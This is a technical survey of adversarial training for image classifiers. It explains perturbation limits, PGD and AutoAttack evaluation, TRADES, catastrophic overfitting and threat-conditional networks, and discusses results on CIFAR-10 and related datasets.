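# Choosing the adversary in adversarial training: how perturbation limits affect robustness and natural accuracy

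## Adversarial training and the limits set on the attacker

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone tampers with the image. During training, an attacking program alters each image to make the classifier err, and the classifier then learns from the altered images under their original labels. The designer sets a limit in advance on how much the attacker can change an image. The size of that limit, and how changes are measured, affect both how well the trained model resists attack and how well it classifies ordinary images.

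### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. The standard softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

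Classifiers trained this way do very well on images like the ones they learned from, but very badly on images altered to fool them. An altered image of this kind that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) shows a picture of a ship that a network labels correctly with 100% confidence. After faint noise is added, the same network labels the picture an airplane with 99.95% confidence, though a person sees no difference. The noise looks random, but an attacker who has the network can compute it by finding which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss.

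### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula, which most later work starts from:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The alteration δ is a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel value, and S is the set of alterations that the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any δ in S can produce on an image with the current parameters. The symbol 𝔼 averages that maximum over images and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟 (in practice, over the training set). The outer minimum is the training, which searches for the parameters θ that make this average as low as possible. If the maximum loss were near zero for every image, no allowed alteration could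 fool the model, because every other allowed alteration would produce a loss no higher than the maximum.

The threat model is the description of what an attacker may do. Here the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, and may add any δ in S to an image x. The perturbation set of an image is the set of all its altered versions x + δ. The designer nearly always defines S by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation limit ε, the largest size allowed. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

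### One step of the attack

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an approximate search has to stand in for it. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In spite of its name it climbs the loss here. For an L-infinity limit, each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where the gradient ∇ₓL tells how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation set.

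Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), and programs divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, so a pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 103. With a step size of 2/255, each step moves the value two levels in a direction set only by the sign of the gradient, not its size. If the gradient is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so the value goes to 105. Two more steps in the same direction give 107 and then 109, which the projection moves back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step gives 106. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel value that starts at 252 can't rise above 255.

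The attack does this to all the pixel values at once. Using the sign makes sense under L-infinity because only the largest change counts against the limit, so the attack can change every other pixel by the same amount and stay within it. For training on colour images, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two levels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took ten, which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimates that such a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The training program then computes the loss on the altered images, updates θ as usual, and attacks the next batch of images using the new parameters.

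An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. It requires much less computation but finds weaker perturbations when the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation set.

### The datasets and the customary limits

Most of the experiments use two collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, ships, trucks and six kinds of animal.

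The usual L-infinity limit on MNIST is 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, which researchers also write as 0.031, or as 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, or roughly 0.5.

The L-infinity limit of 0.031 and the L2 limit of 0.5 can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An L2 attacker can shift a single value by about 128 levels if nothing else changes, but only by about 2.3 levels each if the change is spread evenly over all the values. An L-infinity attacker can shift every value by eight levels, which gives an L2 length of about 1.74, but can't shift any value by more than that. Neither perturbation set therefore contains the other.

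### Natural and robust accuracy

Natural accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack. A robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the attack and ε.

Robust accuracy depends on ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that the same CIFAR-10 classifier, JEM-0, has a robust accuracy of 42.55% at ε = 4/255 and 6.36% at ε = 8/255. Its natural accuracy is 92.82%.

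Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under *every* allowed alteration. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A better attack may succeed on some of those images, so the count is an upper bound on the true figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a natural accuracy of 87.3%, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all at the same ε.

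Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD came close to the worst case. For several test images they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better alterations. This has held up fairly well for networks trained like theirs, but PGD has not held up as a general test of defences.

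### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein traced the failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes the attack fail while leaving every prediction unchanged.

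Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, with settings that nobody has to tune:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn;
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
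- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because a single one can greatly overstate robustness. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

In a test of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues it was only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Recent results also vary with the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a study of fast one-step training, reports robust accuracy for its own method at 8/255 of 51.31% under PGD with fifty steps and 42.43%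 under AutoAttack. Training against a weak attack can also fail to produce robustness. In the same study, a CIFAR-10 network trained against plain FGSM at 16/255 had a natural accuracy of 74.61% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The perturbation set was as large as intended, but the training attack had stopped finding the harmful perturbations in it.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at fixed limits, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation while classifying, since these features tend to defeat standard attacks without making a model more robust. They also mark entries that used extra training data. The model table in the *RobustBench* software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary network with 94.78%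 natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

That first place depends on the attack. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest known result in separate columns, and the two differ for models that use MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations inside a trained network. One of these models falls from 72.08% to 68.94% under an attack adapted to it. Another leads the field with 75.28% in the AutoAttack figures in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but RobustBench's table has it at 73.10%, just behind the entry of Bartoldson and colleagues. AutoAttack is a good common measure, but it still gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

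In Bunzel's survey, 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the L-infinity leaderboard average 87.49% natural accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Ordinary networks of the same or a similar design score on average 7.59 percentage points higher on unaltered images. This loss of natural accuracy is one side of what researchers call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### TRADES, and why its weight is not ε

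The formula of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much natural accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They began by splitting the robust error (the share of images on which some allowed alteration succeeds) into two parts. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong with no attack at all. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

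$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the class probabilities that the network with parameters θ computes for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and only this term uses the true label y. The second term penalizes changes in the prediction. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction on x, and the weight β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets how much that difference counts.

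ε determines which altered images the attacker may choose from, while β determines how heavily training penalizes a changed prediction on one of those images, relative to a mistake on the original. They are easy to confuse because both seem to control robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 while holding ε at 0.031. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced natural accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%, a loss of almost ten points with no change to the perturbation set. A comparison between two training adversaries therefore has to account for β, because a gain in natural accuracy may come from a lower β, which a designer can use without changing the adversary.

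### What the designer decides

Neither formula determines S. Mądry and colleagues wanted it to capture which images look alike to a person, and chose the L-infinity ball as a natural first version. Zhang and colleagues note that "imperceptibly similar" is hard to define in a workable way, which is why researchers fall back on norms. Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier papers, assuming that the true label should stay the same throughout the set. The customary ε is a convention used in place of a judgement about what images show.

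Training cannot check that judgement. In the min-max objective, the label y stays fixed while δ ranges over S, so the model learns to ignore every difference inside the perturbation set, including any that would lead a person to name the picture differently. A larger set protects against more attacks but usually lowers natural accuracy, and past some size it includes images whose true label has changed. The designer can lower ε or measure change with another norm. Another option is to keep the limit but replace the worst-case adversary, which takes the highest loss it can find anywhere in the set, with a restricted adversary that must meet a further condition, such as not crossing a decision boundary. A model trained this way may well score higher on unaltered images, but it is harder to tell whether it is as robust, since it has trained against a weaker adversary.

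## How the size of the limit affects natural and robust accuracy

Every experiment on adversarial training has two perturbation limits. The training ε bounds the attacks used to train the model, and the test ε bounds the attacks used to evaluate it. Most papers use the same value for both, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.

Raising the test ε lets the attacker make larger changes to the input but leaves the model the same. Any change that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the true robust accuracy of a fixed model can't rise as the test ε grows. Raising the training ε produces a different model, and how well it performs can only be determined by experiment.

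### Training at one limit and testing at another

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 model at each of five limits, from 0 (ordinary training) to 8/255, and tested each model at all five. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network design, and attacked the models with twenty-step PGD. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly at each limit.

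| Training ε | No attack | Test ε 1/255 | Test ε 2/255 | Test ε 4/255 | Test ε 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

As the training limit grows, natural accuracy falls from 95.09% to 84.07%, while accuracy at a test limit of 8/255 rises from zero to 43.10%. The first increase, to 1/255, adds by far the most robustness for the natural accuracy lost. It lowers natural accuracy by two points and raises accuracy by about 29 points at a test limit of 1/255 and by 20.5 points at 8/255. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers natural accuracy by 4.4 points, adds 6.5 points at a test limit of 8/255, and makes the model less accurate against the smallest attacks.

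In four of the five columns, the best model is the one whose training limit matches the test limit. The exception is 4/255, where the model trained at 8/255 leads by 65.71% to 65.51%, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000. The same model also leads under AutoAttack, by 56.97% to 56.07%. But on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the model trained at 4/255 is best at 4/255 under both attacks. Under PGD, the matching model is also best in every other column for that network, though two of its leads are 0.05 points or less. Under AutoAttack, the model trained at 4/255 also leads at 2/255, by 79.14% to 77.53%. It seems that matching the limits is usually best and that neighbouring limits are often almost as good. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly describes robustness as highly specific to the limit used in training.

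A matching limit isn't always the right choice for a designer, because most images in ordinary use come from nobody's attack. Suppose that attackers alter a share q of all images, always at 8/255, and leave the rest alone. Overall accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\times \text{natural accuracy} \;+\; q\times \text{accuracy at } 8/255.$$

With the figures in the table, ordinary training gives the highest overall accuracy when q is below about 9%. Training at 1/255 is best from there to about 19%, training at 2/255 up to 25%, and training at 4/255 up to 40%. Training at 8/255 is best only above 40%, even though every attack in this example is at 8/255. The calculation is crude because it counts all mistakes as equally bad. An attacker may care about a few images on which a mistake does great harm, in which case accuracy under attack matters more than overall accuracy.

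Robustness declines gradually as the test limit rises past the training limit. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 63.10% at 5/255, 45.94% at 9/255, 30.32% at 13/255 and 16.96% at 17/255. A TRADES model trained at the same limit was slightly less accurate at 5/255 (61.16%) but slightly more accurate at 17/255 (20.05%). So two models trained at the same ε can rank differently depending on the test ε.

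The loss of natural accuracy from adversarial training also varies with the dataset. Hou and Liu repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images 64 pixels on a side. On CIFAR-100, training at 8/255 lowered the natural accuracy of ResNet-18 from 75.42% to 55.62%, a loss of 19.8 points and nearly twice the loss on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, training at 1/255 lowered natural accuracy only from 60.40% to 60.23%, while accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 35.29% to 52.95%. Even training at 8/255 lowered natural accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by only 8.9 points. We therefore can't assume that a given ε will reduce natural accuracy by the same amount on different datasets, even when their pixel values have the same range.

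Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 model trained at a limit of 8/255 is a weak baseline, so better training would probably make the gain from that limit larger than the table suggests, and the break-even shares above smaller. The model scores only 31.29% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists 44.33% for PGD training with the same design, dataset and limit, and 50.49% when the final model uses a running average of the parameters during training. Hou and Liu's score may be low because they trained for 200 passes through the data, long enough for robust accuracy on test images to start falling again.

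### Training beyond 8/255

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that whether training at 16/255 helps against attacks at 16/255 depends on the training method. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including PGD training, TRADES, and AWP. AWP here means TRADES with an extra step, which shifts the network's parameters in a direction that raises the loss and then trains the network to do well despite the shift. They tested the networks at 16/255 with GAMA, a strong attack that follows gradients for a hundred steps, and Square Attack, the random search that is also part of AutoAttack.

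| Method | Training ε | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

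PGD training continues the pattern seen at smaller limits, but with much larger losses. Doubling the training ε lowers natural accuracy by 16 points and accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by 2.4 points, while raising accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 by 11 points. It therefore doesn't help a designer who expects attacks at 8/255. Most of the loss in natural accuracy comes above 10/255, since the same method trained at that limit still reached 79.38%. However, Addepalli and colleagues had tuned that model to stay near 80%, so its settings may differ in other ways.

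TRADES and AWP get worse on every measure, including robustness at the limit used in training. A TRADES model trained at 8/255 withstands attacks at 16/255 better than one trained at 16/255. Since the model trained at the larger limit loses both natural accuracy and robustness, this can't be a simple exchange of one for the other.

The training attack may be part of the cause. In tests on their own method, Addepalli and colleagues found that the TRADES attack, which maximizes the change in the prediction, was weaker than one that maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and left the model less robust. They also trained a simplified version of their method at a fixed 16/255, with AWP as its base and a cross-entropy attack. It had almost exactly the same natural accuracy as the AWP model in the table, 71.64%, but its accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 was 25.91%, compared with 15.92% for the AWP model.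 Other settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, but it does show that a limit of 16/255 need not produce results as poor as those of TRADES and AWP.

Raising the limit gradually during training also affects accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues hold ε at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raise it steadily to 16/255 at the end, so the average over the whole run is only about 8.5/255. Adding this schedule to the stripped-down version, with everything else unchanged, raised natural accuracy from 71.64% to 77.16%. Accuracy under the GAMA attack rose from 47.59% to 50.49% at 8/255 and fell from 25.91% to 24.93% at 16/255. The model therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of training on the largest perturbations, even though it trains on them only towards the end.

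A related method, extended adversarial training, trains a model at 8/255 and then continues at 16/255 for five passes through the data. In the same set of tests, its PGD version had 72.04% natural accuracy and 23.01% accuracy against GAMA at 16/255. PGD training at 16/255 from the start had seven points lower natural accuracy and was less than four points more accurate against GAMA. Much of the natural accuracy lost at large limits therefore comes from keeping the limit fixed during training, and a designer can avoid that loss without changing the final ε.

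A gradual schedule doesn't prevent some altered images from starting to look like another class at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that an attack has turned partly into a deer, though standard training still labels it a frog. Accuracy figures alone can't show how often this happens or at what limits, because that depends on the images and how people see them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

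The models discussed so far were trained against multi-step attacks. Fast adversarial training saves computation by using a single-step attack, usually some form of FGSM, but with a large training ε it can destroy the model's robustness. Pan and Yao, in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), describe this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, as an abrupt collapse in which robustness drops to nearly zero while natural accuracy stays high.

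Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a CIFAR-10 model trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD, which searches the same perturbation set more thoroughly, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

To see why a large ε invites this, write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes nearby. For a small alteration δ,

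$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

FGSM ignores the curvature term, so it is sure to find the most harmful alteration only if the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set. Doubling the length of δ doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term. At a large ε, the loss after FGSM's single step may therefore be far from the linear estimate, and PGD, which computes a new gradient after each step, can find alterations with much higher loss.

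Training can then make the problem worse, because the model only has to lower the loss at the points FGSM produces. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how closely the direction of the gradient at an image matched that at a random point in its perturbation set, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. This measure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same pass in which robustness vanished.

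In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a limit of 6/255. Starting the attack from a random point extended the range to 9/255, but at 10/255 the models again had zero robust accuracy. The random start helps mainly by making the average alteration smaller. At 8/255, shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 without a random start had nearly the same effect. When they stopped each run before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35% with the shorter step, 45.60% with the random start, and 36.35% with the full step.

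Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), found that with a random start, the collapse occurred once the step exceeded ε at a limit of 8/255, and once it exceeded half of ε at 16/255. Both thresholds equal eight brightness levels. The exact figure depends on the training setup, but the collapse seems to begin at a certain step length, however large the perturbation set is. Ten-step PGD training avoids the problem by taking shorter steps, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests it still reached 30.65% at 16/255.

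Teymourian and colleagues compared four one-step methods at larger limits. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with natural accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at the limit used in training.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
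| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

MultiGrad works at 12/255 but has no robustness left at 16/255, where its natural accuracy is slightly higher than at 12/255. ATAS becomes unreliable at 12/255, where its results vary by almost ten points between runs. Its natural accuracy of 83.89% at 16/255 is misleading without a PGD test. When natural accuracy barely falls, or even rises, as the training limit grows, the first explanation to check is that the training attack has stopped working.

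*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that natural accuracy keeps falling as ε grows, even when one-step training doesn't collapse. N-FGSM, which adds more random noise than usual before its step, loses 26 points of natural accuracy as ε rises from 4/255 to 16/255. But *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM also collapses at larger limits, and Teymourian and colleagues found that it scored only 1.90% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue.

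SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, tries to prevent the collapse by adjusting the step to the curvature of the loss. It compares the gradient g at the start of the step with the gradient g′ at the altered image, and keeps a running average v of the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}.$$

If the gradient does not change along the step, the ratio is 1. The largest step for the next batch is a small constant divided by 1 − v, capped at 2ε, so steps can be long when the loss is nearly linear but must be short when it is curved. When v is 1 or more, SORA uses the cap. The program then draws a separate random step between zero and the maximum for each pixel value, because a model trained only on steps of one length can learn to resist that length alone.

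Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and demonstrate it with a collapsed FGSM model. Under FGSM the model scored 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the test ε, so the attack at 5/255 must have missed alterations within its limit that fool the model. Under PGD the same model scored 0.19% at 3/255.

On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it used the largest step almost throughout, so the adjustment for curvature had little effect and its results were close to N-FGSM's. At 16/255, its natural accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's and its robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower, which looks more like a different trade-off between the two than an overall improvement.

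SORA also shows that the perturbations used in training can exceed the nominal ε. The method adds random noise of up to ε and then takes a step of up to 2ε, without returning the altered image to the perturbation set. At a nominal 8/255, a pixel value can therefore move by as much as 24 levels. Teymourian and colleagues kept the nominal limit at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and capped the total change at 1.5ε, 2ε and 2.5ε. As the cap increased, natural accuracy fell from 83.97% to 79.84% to 75.87%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 45.70% to 48.70% to 49.36%. Increasing the nominal training limit typically has the same effect. A fair comparison between training methods therefore needs to account for the size of the perturbations they actually use.

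A designer cannot detect a collapse in robustness from the training loss. Pan saved the parameters of an FGSM model every hundred batches. Within one such interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70%. Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, ordinary training has almost no tendency to move the parameters back.

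Pan proposes testing the model with PGD after each pass through the data and resetting its parameters to the running average if robustness has dropped by more than eight points. With a one-step method designed for the purpose, the reset reduced the number of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed at 8/255 from two of four to none. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, level with PGD training that uses averaged parameters. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged parameters drift as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes gradients that change direction within the perturbation set. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

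### Training over a range of limits

Instead of using one fixed ε, adversarial training can draw a limit at random for each batch. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, giving each of their limits an equal chance. Its natural accuracy was 87.59%, and its accuracy under PGD was 67.01% at 4/255 and 39.21% at 8/255. Compared with a model trained only at 8/255, its accuracy was 3.5 points higher on unaltered images and 3.9 points lower under attack at 8/255. It performed similarly to the model trained at 4/255, with slightly lower natural accuracy and slightly more robustness to large attacks. The result is a compromise because one set of parameters has to handle every limit.

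Hou and Liu's proposal is to tell the network which limit to prepare for. Their threat-conditional network takes ε as a second input beside the image. A small added network turns ε into two numbers for each channel of a layer's output (a channel is one of the many feature maps that the layer computes). One number rescales the channel and the other shifts it:

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon).$$

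Here F(x) is the layer's ordinary output, Γ and B are the numbers computed from ε, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own factor. Before computing Γ and B, the program converts ε into a list of sines and cosines with different frequencies, because the raw number alone was too little input for the added network. The rest of the parameters are the same for every limit, and the additions make the network only 4.6% larger.

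During training, the program draws a limit, attacks the images within that limit, and gives the network the same limit as input. It draws zero more often than any other value, which favours natural accuracy. This bias doesn't explain the whole improvement, because when all five limits were equally likely, the network still had 92.08% natural accuracy and 43.45% robust accuracy at 8/255, both well above the compromise model's.

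With the bias, and given the correct ε as input in every test, the network scored 93.85% on unaltered images and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255. It equals or beats each of the five separately trained models at the limit that model was trained on, except on natural accuracy, where ordinary training remains ahead. It also did well at limits it had not trained on. At 6/255, with the input set to 8/255, it scored 57.63%, compared with 54.47% for the model trained at 8/255.

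On ResNet-18, the threat-conditional network outperforms the models trained separately at 4/255 and 8/255 under FGSM and PGD, but not under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks. Its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 is 25.28%, six points below the model trained at that limit, and it also trails the matching models at 2/255 and 4/255. On WideResNet-28-10 the gap at 8/255 grows to 13 points, 24.47% against 37.51%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or surpasses the best separately trained model under all the attacks.

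An older design, *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), also lets the user adjust a trained model, but its extra input is the weight that training gives to robustness, comparable to β in TRADES. The user can then trade natural accuracy against robustness without assuming anything about the attack.

### Who supplies ε

The threat-conditional network reaches 93.85% natural accuracy only with an input of 0, and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255 only with an input of 8/255. To get both, a defender would need to know whether an attacker has altered each image and by how much. The defender can't measure the change because they see the altered image without the original.

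Hou and Liu tested what happens when the input is wrong. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 falls to 11.68% when the input is fixed at 0, and natural accuracy is 87.44% when it is fixed at 8/255. On these figures, a user who must choose one of these settings gets higher overall accuracy with 8/255 if attacks at 8/255 affect more than about 16% of images.

Hou and Liu leave unknown attack strengths to future work, and suggest estimating ε or detecting attacks. Either would add a component that the attacker can also try to fool. An attacker who knows the whole system would look for images that both mislead the classifier and make the estimated ε too small, so the system's accuracy could be lower than in tests with the correct ε. Averaging over several models needs no ε as input, but it does not solve the problem. An ensemble with five times as many parameters as a single ResNet-18 had 94.46% natural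 accuracy but only 20.13% accuracy against attacks at ε = 8/255.

Without a reliable estimate, the user has to fix the threat input in advance, and the threat-conditional network becomes an ordinary classifier with one level of robustness. With the input fixed at 8/255, it has 87.44% natural accuracy and 25.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The model Hou and Liu trained at 8/255 has 84.07% natural accuracy and 31.29% robust accuracy.

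## How the shape of the perturbation set affects the trained model

Changing ε changes the size of a perturbation set but not its shape. The shape depends on how the designer measures change, and it determines whether an attacker may alter many pixels slightly, alter a few drastically, or move the whole image. A model trained on one kind of alteration is often weak against another, so researchers have tried training on several kinds at once.

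### Three norm balls around one image

All the alterations within a norm limit form a "ball" around the image, though only the L2 ball is round. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the L-infinity ball is a cube in that many dimensions, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes. The table compares the three balls at the usual L-infinity and L2 limits and at an L1 limit of 12, which is common in work on several norms.

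| Perturbation set | Largest change to one value | Change if all values move equally | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| L2, 128/255 | 128 levels | 2.3 levels | 0.50 |
| L1, 12 | 255 levels | 1.0 level | 3.46 |

The corners of the cube lie about three and a half times the L2 limit away from the original image. A point chosen at random inside the cube has an L2 length of about 1.00, so nearly all of the cube lies outside the L2 ball. The L2 ball reaches sixteen times as far as the cube along any single colour value. An L1 attacker can change individual values even more, and can turn four black pixels completely white by using one unit of the budget for each of their twelve colour values. Spread over the whole image, the same L1 budget moves each value by less than one level.

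Even with the L1 ball added, none of the sets contains another, so a model that resisted every alteration in one set could still fail on an alteration in another. Whether one set contains another depends on the limits as well as the norms. The cube would fit inside the L2 ball if the cube's limit were below about 2.3/255.

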